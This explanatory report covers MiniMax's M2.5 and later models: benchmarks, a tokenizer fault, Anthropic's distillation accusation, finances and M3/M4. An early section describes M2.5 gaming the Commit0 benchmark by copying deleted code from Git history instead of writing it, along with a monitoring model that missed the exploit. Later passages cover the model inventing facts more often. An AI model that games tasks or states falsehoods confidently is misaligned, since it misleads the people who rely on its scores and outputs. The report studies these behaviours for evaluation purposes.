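The index averages scores for five kinds of work: repairing bugs, building software from scratch, front-end development, writing tests and gathering information. OpenHands singled out M2.5's ability to build new software. M2.5's score for that work came from Commit0, a benchmark in which most of the code is removed from a real project and the agent has to write it again.

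Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) found in *Hodoscope* that M2.5 had been copying the missing code from the project's Git history, which still contained the original. It listed the earlier versions with the command `git log`, then opened one and copied the code.

Their tool, Hodoscope, looks for behaviour that sets one model apart, without a list of known tricks. It works in these steps:

1. A language model summarises every action in the trajectories and leaves out details of the particular project.
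2. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions have similar lists.
3. The tool plots the actions on a map and highlights areas where one model's actions are unusually common.
4. A person opens a few actions from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

On Commit0, searches of the Git history formed a cluster that stood out for M2.5. The behaviour was common enough that someone picking M2.5's actions at random would have found a clear case after about six, on average.

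OpenHands then removed the history and ran the tests again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, gives the results:

| Model | Score with history | Score without history | Time with history | Time without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
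| M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 projects. If so, M2.5 went from completing eight projects to completing three, and each of the other models completed two fewer. M2.5 also took almost four times as long when it had to write the code itself.

If the five parts of the index count equally, the correction lowers M2.5's overall score by about six points. Neubig does not give the model's corrected rank, so the claim that it had overtaken Claude Sonnet may no longer be true.

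Neubig blames the benchmark's design and still considers M2.5 a capable model. Blaming the design is reasonable, since a programmer who has lost some code would want an agent to recover it from the Git history. But the task was to write the code again, and M2.5 retrieved the old code from the history more than any other model tested. If MiniMax left the Git history in its training containers, reinforcement learning could have rewarded M2.5 for finding answers there.

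Some versions of SWE-bench's containers had the same weakness. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent copying a fix from the Git history, it called the action "a routine investigation step" until they also gave it a report of the exploit, in effect telling it what to look for. MiniMax's notes on its 80.2 score do not mention Git history, so it is unclear whether M2.5 could have used the shortcut on SWE-bench too.

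### Knowledge, office work and invented facts

Artificial Analysis found a smaller overall improvement than MiniMax's coding scores suggested. In a February article, it gave M2.5 a score of 42 on its Intelligence Index, two points more than M2.1. Among open-weight models, M2.5 tied with GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, behind GLM-5 (50) and Kimi K2.5 (47).

The firm also provides a direct check on some of MiniMax's figures, because MiniMax had followed its methods for tests without tools. These are M2.5's scores as measured by each company:

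| Test | MiniMax | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 69.5 | 66 |

Only the result for long documents differs from MiniMax's reported score by more than two points. MiniMax appears to have reported these scores accurately, which gives some reason to trust its other figures that outsiders cannot check.

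M2.5's clearest gain was in office work. In GDPval-AA, models use a terminal and the web to produce presentations, analyses and other documents. An automatic judge compares the results in pairs, and the firm converts the outcomes into Elo ratings. M2.5 was rated 1215, up from 1079 for M2.1. Under the usual Elo formula, that 136-point lead means M2.5 would win about 69% of comparisons with M2.1. This supports MiniMax's claim of a large improvement in office work, although GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 rated higher.

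M2.5 also became more likely to invent facts. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of questions it failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This rose from 67% for M2.1 to 88% for M2.5, almost the same as the original M2's 89%. For every 100 questions, the results work out roughly as follows:

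| | M2.1 | M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 25 |
| Wrong | 52 | 66 |
| Declined | 26 | 9 |

M2.5 got three more questions right and 14 more wrong. MiniMax did not mention the change in its announcement. The fault was not permanent, since Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of only 34% for M2.7 in March.

### Longer agent tasks

M2.5 did poorly in several outside tests that resemble an assistant's daily work. PinchBench tests models on jobs such as managing files and calendars, using the assistant harness OpenClaw. Kilo Code, a maker of coding tools, lists M2.5's average score on PinchBench as 68.0%, 44th of 50 models. M2.5 took an average of 21 minutes per task. Many of the models ranked above it may be newer, so the rank is weaker evidence of how it compared with its rivals in February.

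The model's Hugging Face page lists lower scores of 6.2 on APEX-Agents, which covers professional work such as law and finance, and 27.1 on WildClawBench. *WildClawBench* (2026) also uses OpenClaw, with tasks such as preparing a digest of new research papers, scheduling meetings and repairing an image-recognition program. Some of its tasks involve pictures, and M2.5 reads only text, so part of the low score is due to this limitation rather than poor planning.

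These results agree with MiniMax's own tests, in which M2.5 was much weaker on long, open-ended jobs than on bug repairs.

### Why the models could not write "Ma Jiaqi"

Users in China found that the M2 models could not write the name of Ma Jiaqi (马嘉祺), leader of the boy band Teens in Times, when a question called for it. The models could still identify Ma's group and when Ma's career began. MiniMax published an explanation on WeChat on 9 May, according to taibo.cn's *MiniMax responds with a lengthy article* (2026). The English version is dated 26 May (MiniMax, 2026).

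The models split the name into two tokens, one for the surname 马 and one for the whole given name 嘉祺. MiniMax first suspected that it had used different token lists in different stages of training. It ruled this out by testing the model from before fine-tuning, which wrote the name without difficulty. The later training data contained fewer than five examples with the 嘉祺 token.

The fault lay in the output layer, the last part of the model, which chooses the next token. This layer stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each of the 200,064 tokens. It multiplies each vector by the model's current internal state to get a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. In its simplest form, training changes a token's vector by this rule:

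`wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h`

Here `wᵢ` is the vector for token *i*, `h` is the internal state, `η` is the size of the training step, `pᵢ` is the probability the model gave the token, and `yᵢ` is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that almost never appears, `yᵢ` is nearly always 0, so each step pushes its vector slightly away from the current state. Over a long training run, these pushes can move the vector far from where it began.

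The input layer has separate vectors for the tokens a model reads. A token's input vector hardly changes unless the token appears in the text, so the models could still understand the name after they could no longer write it.

Before fine-tuning, the output vectors closest to 嘉祺 mostly belonged to other Chinese names. Afterwards, some belonged to markers for tool calls and file editing. MiniMax's recommended settings make the loss worse because they prevent the model from outputting the least likely tokens, which together account for about 5% of the probability.

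The problem extended beyond one singer. MiniMax compared each token's output vector before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity fell below 0.95 for 9,805 tokens, or 4.9% of the total. Japanese was by far the worst affected language, with 29.7% of its tokens below 0.95, compared with 3.9% for Chinese.

This also helped explain why M2.5 sometimes mixed other languages into Japanese conversations. In one test, MiniMax asked in Japanese when people give New Year's money to children, and Russian characters appeared in 47 of 100 answers. The model also made copying errors. When asked to repeat the Chinese word for land tax three times, it wrote a similar-looking word that means "advantage".

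MiniMax repaired the model with about 500 training conversations. Each asked the model to repeat a shuffled list of some 8,000 tokens, so that every token appeared in the answers at least 20 times overall. Afterward, no vector's similarity was below 0.97, the model could write Ma's name, and Russian characters appeared in only one of the 100 Japanese answers. The benefit for Korean is unclear because MiniMax gives two different figures, 49% and 30%, for how often Chinese characters had appeared before the repair.

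MiniMax's explanation is convincing because adding the missing tokens in the experiment removed most of the faults. Some doubts remain about programming and scientific writing, since commands from LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, were also among the tokens that had changed most. MiniMax considered this reasonable because such commands are rare in conversations, but it did not report whether the model could still write them. The company says later updates fixed the fault, though the original M2.5 weights presumably still have it.

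### Few safety tests

Neither MiniMax's release announcement nor its May technical report includes safety tests of M2.5. Such tests usually check whether a model helps with dangerous requests, obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or damages files while trying to finish a task. They are particularly useful for an open-weight agent, because the developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw copies already downloaded.

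Outside research provides little evidence about whether M2.5 behaves safely. *SecRespond* (2026) ran it as an agent that investigates and repairs computers after a break-in. M2.5's scores on individual checks ranged from 0 to 2.67, while stronger models reached 3.00 on some. These scores measure skill at defending a system, not the safety of the model's own behavior. *WildClawBench* includes a group of safety tasks, but the score of 27.1 on M2.5's Hugging Face page combines them with the benchmark's other tasks.

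In OpenHands' informal trials, M2.5 finished every job the testers gave it, sometimes after further instructions, but it once pushed its changes to the wrong branch of a project. That mistake could overwrite a colleague's work or put untested code into use, and is a small example of what a safety test might check for. M2.5 also sometimes failed to put its answer between the required markers, a less serious mistake that lowered its benchmark score for gathering information by a few points.

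## Users, investors and the dispute over distillation

Despite M2.5's weaknesses on longer tasks, developers took it up quickly, and within two weeks it led the rankings on OpenRouter, the service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's data of 24 February, reported by Dataconomy and Aigazine, and a later report from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) give these weekly totals:

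| Model | Data of 24 February | Reported 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 2.45 trillion tokens | 1.7 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.21 trillion | More than 600 billion |
| GLM-5 | 881 billion | More than 600 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not given | 997 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not given | 798 billion |

The first total averages 350 billion tokens a day. M2 had been the first Chinese model to pass 50 billion a day on OpenRouter, according to MiniMax (2026). Although M2.5 had been available for only about two weeks, its total for February had reached 4.55 trillion tokens by the 26th, ahead of Kimi K2.5's 4.02 trillion, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*.

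### What a token ranking counts

OpenRouter counts the tokens that pass through each model, not the people who use it or the money they spend. Agents produce very high counts because they resend the same text with every call. In MiniMax's own SWE-bench test, M2.5 used 3.52 million tokens per task. At that rate, 2.45 trillion tokens would cover about 700,000 bug repairs, which 10,000 programmers could request in a week at ten a day each.

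Low prices also raise the token count. SWE-rebench's results imply that a token cost about 15 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with M2.5, so the same spending would buy about 15 times as many tokens from M2.5. M2.5 also uses more tokens on the same problems, which is a disadvantage for the user but moves the model up the ranking.

M2.5's lead looks much smaller when measured by spending. 2.45 trillion tokens would cost developers about US$220,000 with the caching discount estimated earlier for coding agents, and at least US$735,000 without caching.

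Free use can distort the ranking further. MiniMax was offering M2 for free when that model reached OpenRouter's top three, and it paid for a period of free M2.5 use on OpenHands' service. OpenRouter listed M2.5 at the normal price at launch, so much of the early use there was probably paid for. But a coding tool can route requests through OpenRouter and pay for its users' tokens, and the ranking does not separate those requests from the rest.

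The ranking also leaves out companies that buy directly from a model's developer or run the weights on their own machines. Chinese models accounted for 61% of the 8.7 trillion tokens used on OpenRouter's top ten models, as Aigazine explains. Dataconomy mistakenly reported this as their share of all token use on OpenRouter.

MiniMax's own figures include use outside OpenRouter. The company reported that average daily use of its M2 models in February was more than six times that of December, and that use through its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, had grown more than tenfold. It gave no totals, and the February average includes M2.1 and the days before M2.5 came out, so it doesn't show how much of the growth M2.5 caused.

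### The share price and the accounts

MiniMax's shares, sold at HK$165 in January, peaked at HK$970 on 20 February, nine days after M2.5's release. On 23 February they fell more than 13%, and Zhipu's fell nearly 23%. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that analysts connected Zhipu's fall with its troubled launch of GLM-5. It's hard to say how much M2.5 contributed to MiniMax's earlier rise, since investors were also buying Zhipu's shares.

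MiniMax shares closed at HK$752.50 on 2 March, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). That evening the company held a call about its first annual results since the listing. Revenue in 2025 was US$79.0 million, above analysts' average forecast of US$71.4 million, according to Zhu's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*.

The net loss was US$1.87 billion, of which US$1.59 billion was the accounting charge on preferred shares described earlier. MiniMax had issued these shares to its investors. Reuters reporters Mo and Goh attributed most of the loss to these financial instruments, but mistakenly wrote that MiniMax "holds" them.

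None of the 2025 revenue came from M2.5. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) is more useful because it covers the months after the model's release. In this table, the figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

| US$ million | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
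| Revenue | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 |
| Revenue from the Open Platform and other business services | 9.2 | 16.8 | 73.9 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 12.1% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 124.3 | 128.4 | 296.9 |
| Adjusted net loss | 138.7 | 112.1 | 293.0 |

Revenue from business services more than quadrupled from the previous six months and became the larger part of the company's revenue. MiniMax attributed the growth to more paying customers, more API calls and its Token Plan subscription. It does not break down the revenue by model, and the figure also includes sales of newer language models and of video and speech services.

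The extra sales brought in surprisingly little gross profit. MiniMax reported that its gross margin rose to 17.9% in the first half of 2026 from 12.1% a year earlier and credited more efficient infrastructure, but the margin was only about half that of the preceding six months. Business services had a gross margin of 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. If the margin on consumer products was still about 5%, the margin on business services was only about 25% in the first half of 2026. MiniMax doesn't explain the fall, but low token prices and rented computing are both possible explanations.

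### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February, twelve days after M2.5 first became available, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It wrote that they had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) divides the exchanges as follows:

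| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by agents, and using and coordinating tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, programming, operating a computer and vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and avoiding censored topics |

MiniMax therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the total, and its requests covered the abilities it advertised in M2.5. Anthropic did not say how many of the accounts MiniMax used. Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, which Chinese companies use because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

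Anthropic said it identified MiniMax from data attached to the requests and from the infrastructure behind them, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic names neither MiniMax's model nor the new Claude model, and gives no dates for the campaign. M2.5 is an obvious candidate because it was MiniMax's latest release, but the account could also fit M2.1. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 about a month before M2.1 came out and Opus 4.6 about a week before M2.5. If the new Claude model was Opus 4.6, its answers came too late for most of M2.5's two months of training and would have been more useful for a later model.

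### Could the exchanges have been ordinary use?

Anthropic did not publish the requests, so outsiders can judge only whether the numbers are plausible. If each exchange was one call to Claude and a typical trajectory had 50 calls, 13 million exchanges would make 260,000 trajectories. That is about one for each of the 200,000 or more environments MiniMax used to train M2.5.

MiniMax also had reasons to use Claude other than training on its answers, such as comparing its own models with Anthropic's, which it did regularly. But four runs of SWE-bench Verified at 50 calls per task would take only 100,000 exchanges, and 13 million is 130 times that number.

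Programming by MiniMax's staff could account for more of the calls. The company had 568 full-time employees in June 2026, so 13 million calls over six months would be about 175 per employee per working day, or three or four tasks of 50 calls each. That is a lot for a whole company, including people who do not program, but coding agents could generate that many.

The volume alone therefore doesn't prove distillation. Anthropic also relied on the pattern of the requests, which it described as highly repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities. Such a pattern would be stronger evidence, but the example prompt Anthropic published is its own approximation and concerns data analysis, whereas the requests it attributed to MiniMax concerned programming. Kyle Chan, an analyst quoted by O'Brien of the Associated Press, has said it is hard to distinguish unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests.

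### Replies and objections

None of the three companies had responded publicly or to journalists when TechInformed published its report. MiniMax is not known to have replied publicly to the February accusation since then, and its results statement of 2 March does not mention it. Investors did not seem alarmed. The accusation reached Hong Kong on 24 February, after the large fall in MiniMax's shares, and by 11.05 that morning the shares had risen 5.5% to HK$886.50.

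Some critics thought Anthropic's complaint was hypocritical. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "How dare they steal what Anthropic stole from human programmers", according to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. His objection is to Anthropic's own use of other people's code as training data, and it doesn't settle whether MiniMax used false accounts.

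Others questioned how harmful distillation is. Tech.co's *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* summarises arguments that distillation helps a company catch up but not take the lead, and that it keeps any one laboratory from getting too far ahead. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but it objects to companies that take a competitor's abilities without permission and may release them without the original safeguards. Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

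China's Ministry of Commerce replied to similar American charges in the summer, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The ministry said the charges lacked evidence and were a double standard, since American companies had distilled Chinese models too. According to a note in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry also described distillation as common in both countries.

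### "Strong teacher models"

MiniMax wrote in its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, that some of its training trajectories came from "strong teacher models". Training on these is distillation in the ordinary sense of the word.

The phrase does not identify Claude, since the teachers could have been MiniMax's own earlier models or open-weight models from other companies, whose licences often allow such training. Yu and colleagues used M2.5 as a teacher when they trained their small models on its successful trajectories. MiniMax's report also covers models up to M2.7, so some of the teachers' output may not have been used to train M2.5.

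MiniMax could settle much of the question by naming the teacher models and saying how it got access to them. It would still be hard to tell how much of M2.5's ability came from those models' answers and how much from reinforcement learning. Comparing M2.5 with a version trained without the teacher models' data would help, but MiniMax has not published such a test.

### The response in Washington

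On 23 April the White House science office issued a memo on distillation by foreign companies, mainly in China. The memo named no company, but Defense One (2026) quotes it as saying that distilled products "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". M2.5's results had this pattern. Its scores were close to those of Opus 4.6 on familiar Python bugs, but the gap was wider on new ones. Ordinary training on tasks that resemble a benchmark can produce the same pattern.

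The memo told government departments to share information with American AI companies and consider ways to hold foreign companies accountable. It imposed no sanctions, as The Next Web notes. A day earlier, a committee of the House of Representatives had approved a bill to list and punish companies that extract the abilities of American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

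Existing law offered Anthropic limited help. Distillation is not in itself illegal (Deccan Chronicle, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026), and in June the export controls did not cover it (Osmonbekov, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026). MiniMax reported no material contingent liabilities, or possible future debts, at the end of June. That is weak evidence about the dispute, because the company did not list the film studios' lawsuit either.

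In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models on a large scale and adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies named MiniMax among six Chinese companies that had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). This gave official support to Anthropic's accusation, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies themselves.

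*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The Senate's defence bill, which had not yet become law, would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese companies, including MiniMax. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, so an American contractor could not avoid the ban by fine-tuning M2.5 and renaming it. MiniMax's Model License already forbids military use.

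Technical barriers had a more immediate effect. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported, based on early evidence, that they had reduced the data distillers took by about 90 to 99%. Zhou describes several of the measures, including limits on editing a conversation's history and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful.

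A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that protection against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship, and that Moonshot might need a year or more between major releases if it lost its overseas computing. It reports no such delay at MiniMax. MiniMax also rents much of its training computing, but the rule's effect depends on where that computing is and which chips it uses.

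## March to December 2026: M2.7, M3 and M4

MiniMax kept replacing its models while the dispute over distillation continued. M2.7 succeeded M2.5 as the flagship on 18 March, 34 days after the M2.5 announcement. M3 followed on 1 June and M4 on 3 December. M2.7 came from further training on the same design, but M3 and M4 were new and much larger models.

### M2.7's gains over M2.5

M2.7 improved most on the long, open-ended tasks that M2.5 had done badly. The scores come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*.

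| Benchmark | M2.5 | M2.7 | Change | M2.7's remaining gap to Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Modeling Pro | 33.8 | 57.0 | +23.2 | 12.0 |
| MLE Bench Lite | 51.5 | 66.6 | +15.1 | 9.1 |
| RISE (web research) | 50.2 | 64.3 | +14.1 | 4.2 |
| NL2Repo | 26.6 | 39.8 | +13.2 | 3.9 |
| HyperTask | 59.4 | 67.6 | +8.2 | 8.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.1 | 76.5 | +2.4 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 56.2 | +0.8 | 1.1 |
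| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.2 | 81.8 | −3.4 | 7.3 |

Bug repair scores hardly changed, since M2.5 was already close to the leading models there. Four of the five largest gains are on MiniMax's own benchmarks, but M2.7 also improved clearly in outside tests. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives the model 50 on the Intelligence Index, eight points more than M2.5 and the same as GLM-5. Its Elo rating for office work is 1494, up from 1203 for M2.5, which means it would win about 84% of comparisons between the two.

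M2.7 may not have done worse than M2.5 on MMLU-Pro, because M2.5's Hugging Face page gives a lower score of 80.1, which M2.7 slightly exceeded. Artificial Analysis found that M2.7 invented far fewer facts than M2.5, but only because it declined to answer more often. M2.7 also scored 11 points lower than M2.5 on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test.

M2.7 cost the same per token as M2.5 but used 55% more output tokens on the index. Running the whole index therefore cost US$176 instead of US$125.

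### M2.7's work on its own training

MiniMax described M2.7 as "deeply participating in its own evolution". Researchers planned experiments, and M2.7 managed the training runs by reading the logs, investigating unusual measurements, repairing code and adjusting settings. People reviewed the results and made the major decisions. MiniMax estimates that the model did 30% to 50% of the team's daily work on these experiments, but doesn't explain how it measured that share.

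In a separate experiment, MiniMax had M2.7 improve one of the company's programming harnesses over 100 rounds without human help. In each round the model studied failed attempts, changed the harness's code and tested the new version. Among other changes, it added a check for agents stuck in a loop and found better combinations of settings. MiniMax reports a 30% gain on its internal tests.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* does not say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points, or whether MiniMax measured it on tasks that M2.7 had not used while making the changes. The second omission matters because trying many versions on the same tasks favours those that score well by chance. Suppose 100 harnesses were equally good, and the model had an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks with any of them. The best would typically solve about 62 or 63, an apparent gain of about 25% over the average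 of 50. M2.7's changes may well have been real improvements, since loop detection is a sensible addition, but a test on new tasks would show how large they were.

MiniMax also presents the MLE Bench Lite result as evidence of self-improvement. After each attempt at a machine-learning contest, M2.7 wrote notes, criticised its own work and used the criticism to plan the next attempt. Its medal rate rose over the 24 hours, and the best of three runs earned 15 medals in 22 contests. The improvement was in the solutions and notes, not in M2.7's parameters. The harness allowed web searches, so the model may have found published solutions to some of these past contests.

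### Agent teams

MiniMax also promoted M2.7's ability to work in "Agent Teams", in which several agents share a job. One agent might write a new feature while another writes its tests and a third reviews the code. On 27 May, MiniMax announced an upgrade to MiniMax Agent that was built around such teams and aimed at long-running tasks.

This is closer than anything in M2.5's announcement to the loosest meaning of "parallel programming", several agents working on a program at once. If the February press report was describing MiniMax's plans for agents in general, M2.7 may have delivered part of them. Teams of agents can finish sooner when the parts of a job are independent, but they use more tokens if every agent has to read the same files.

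### A stricter licence

MiniMax withheld M2.7's weights for more than three weeks after launching the model. Çelebi (2026), in *MiniMax M2.7 matches GPT-5.3-Codex in software engineering tasks*, dates their release to 12 April. The licence was much stricter than M2.5's, which allows paid products. Anyone may use M2.7 for non-commercial purposes, but "commercial use requires prior written authorization" (ScanCode LicenseDB, *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*).

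M2.5 therefore remained the newest MiniMax flagship that businesses could run on their own machines without asking permission, at least until M3 came out. The restriction may also have discouraged hosting companies. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M2.7* lists two providers for M2.7, compared with four for M2.5.

### Sparse attention in M3

M3 has 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. It accepts images and video as well as text, and MiniMax says it can operate a desktop computer. Its context window of up to one million tokens is about five times as long as M2.5's.

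Full attention would have made such a window very expensive. M3 uses MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) instead, which works in three steps:

1. It divides the stored data about earlier tokens into blocks.
2. For each new token, a quick filter selects the blocks most likely to matter.
3. The model compares the new token only with the tokens in those blocks.

Suppose a text of one million tokens is divided into 10,000 blocks of 100 tokens, and the filter selects 100 blocks. For each new token, the model scores all 10,000 blocks and then compares the new token with the 10,000 tokens in the selected blocks. This takes about 20,000 comparisons instead of the million that full attention would need.

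MiniMax also changed the order in which the processor does this work. M3's software takes each block in turn and gathers all the tokens that selected it, so it reads the block only once, whereas a simpler program that went token by token might fetch the same block thousands of times. MiniMax reports that its method is more than four times as fast as two open-source alternatives.

At a context of one million tokens, M3 needs one-twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation, according to MiniMax. It reads a prompt more than nine times as fast and writes more than 15 times as fast. These gains are much smaller for short texts, where attention accounts for less of the computation.

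### Why MiniMax changed its mind

MiniMax had rejected efficient attention for M2 after the experiments with Lightning Attention and sliding windows described earlier. MSA avoids some of the problems MiniMax found. Unlike a sliding window, it can select a block from anywhere in the text, and unlike Lightning Attention, it keeps the original data. According to VentureBeat, this deals with the loss of precision and the difficulty of caching repeated text.

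Efficient attention had also become more useful to MiniMax, which wanted agents to work for longer on bigger projects and found that context length was one of the main obstacles. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* had already predicted that efficient attention would matter more as contexts grew, and said the company was investing in the data, tests and software needed for it.

The remaining risk is that the filter will miss an important block. If it misses the block containing an instruction the agent read 800,000 tokens ago, the model cannot use that instruction at that step. MiniMax reports that MSA matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" in several comparisons. But MiniMax-Text-01 also passed such comparisons at first, so evidence from long agent tasks is more useful than standard benchmark scores.

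### M3's mixed results

MiniMax also added a simulated user to its training tasks for M3. Like real programmers, the simulated user clarifies its requests, objects to a design or changes the subject. In most coding environments, the agent receives one request and works until it finishes.

MiniMax reported that M3 scored 59.0 on SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder, that was ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and just behind Claude Opus 4.7. On SWE-bench Verified, SemiAnalysis lists M3's self-reported score as 80.5, only 0.3 points above M2.5's, so the older benchmark could hardly distinguish the two models any more.

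Outside tests were less favourable. entrpi's *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* (2026) describes a run on 113 requests for new features in open-source projects, using mini-SWE-agent. M3 completed 15 of them, or 13.3%, and four more when the tester raised the limit on each run. Half of the attempts took at least 325 steps, so the median cost was US$7.48 per task despite M3's low price per token.

By November, M3 scored only 19 on a newer and harder version of the Intelligence Index, while M3.1 Flash, a newer and cheaper MiniMax model, scored 29. Artificial Analysis then listed M3's context window on MiniMax's service as 512,000 tokens, half the advertised maximum.

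### M4 and Chinese chips

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, about 12 times as many as M2.5, and uses 66 billion of them for each token. *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) described a model of almost the same size in July. MiniMax's staff called it M3 Pro, and the company hoped to release it as early as the third quarter. As with M2.2, the name changed before release, but this time the release came later than planned.

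MiniMax designed M4 to run on several kinds of chip, including Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip business. This could make the company less dependent on American processors, but Chinese chips have relatively little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's data while it works. M3's attention mechanism reduced computation but still had to store data for the whole text.

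MiniMax says M4's new version of sparse attention cuts that stored data to a quarter per token. A companion system moves most of what remains to solid-state drives, which are cheaper but slower, and keeps only frequently used blocks in fast memory. To avoid waiting for the drives, it predicts which blocks a later layer will need and loads them while the processor works on an earlier layer.

MiniMax claims that M4 on Huawei's chip produces three times as much text as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's GB300, when each user receives 100 tokens per second. Huawei's chip has half the memory of the GB300 and 13% of its computing power. The comparison suggests that a suitable model design can make up for much of the gap in hardware. It doesn't show that Huawei's chip is faster, because both the model and the chip differ and the Kimi figures come from SemiAnalysis.

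### What M4 kept from M2.5's training

MiniMax also used CISPO, M2.5's learning algorithm, in training M4. It used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training computation for reinforcement learning. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026), a Chinese blogger's review, reports that the company plans to raise this to 50%.

MiniMax trained separate specialist models in 28 fields and then merged them, instead of training one model on a mixture of tasks as it had for M2.5. It also abandoned the central principle of the M2 series, which was to use very few active parameters. M4 uses almost seven times as many parameters per token as M2.5.

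### M4 against its rivals

Artificial Analysis tested M4 within two days of its release. The results below come mainly from IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| | M3 | M4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, current version | 19 | 47 | 47 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (command-line tasks) | 2% | 56% | 68% |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (work on whole code projects) | Not given | 33% | 25% |
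| Average cost per index task | US$1.29 | US$1.74 | US$3.68 |

M4 matched Kimi K3.1 Pro overall at less than half the cost, but Kimi was clearly better at the command line. The best closed models remained well ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, according to 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026), and the blogger 有机大橘子 counted 11 closed models above M4.

MiniMax's own results are similar. It reported 30 scores covering programming, science, chip design, finance and other agent work, and M4 ranked first among Chinese open models on 27 of them. M4 still trailed the leading foreign models, according to 财新's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

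M4 is also slow to finish tasks. In *MiniMax-M4*, Artificial Analysis reports that the model generates 146 output tokens per second but takes an average of 16.9 minutes per index task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similarly priced models. M4 used twice as many output tokens as the median model. 有机大橘子 also found that even a web page usually took at least ten minutes. MiniMax had rewarded M2.5 for finishing sooner. Whether or not it did the same for M4, long reasoning cancelled out much of the benefit of fast text generation.

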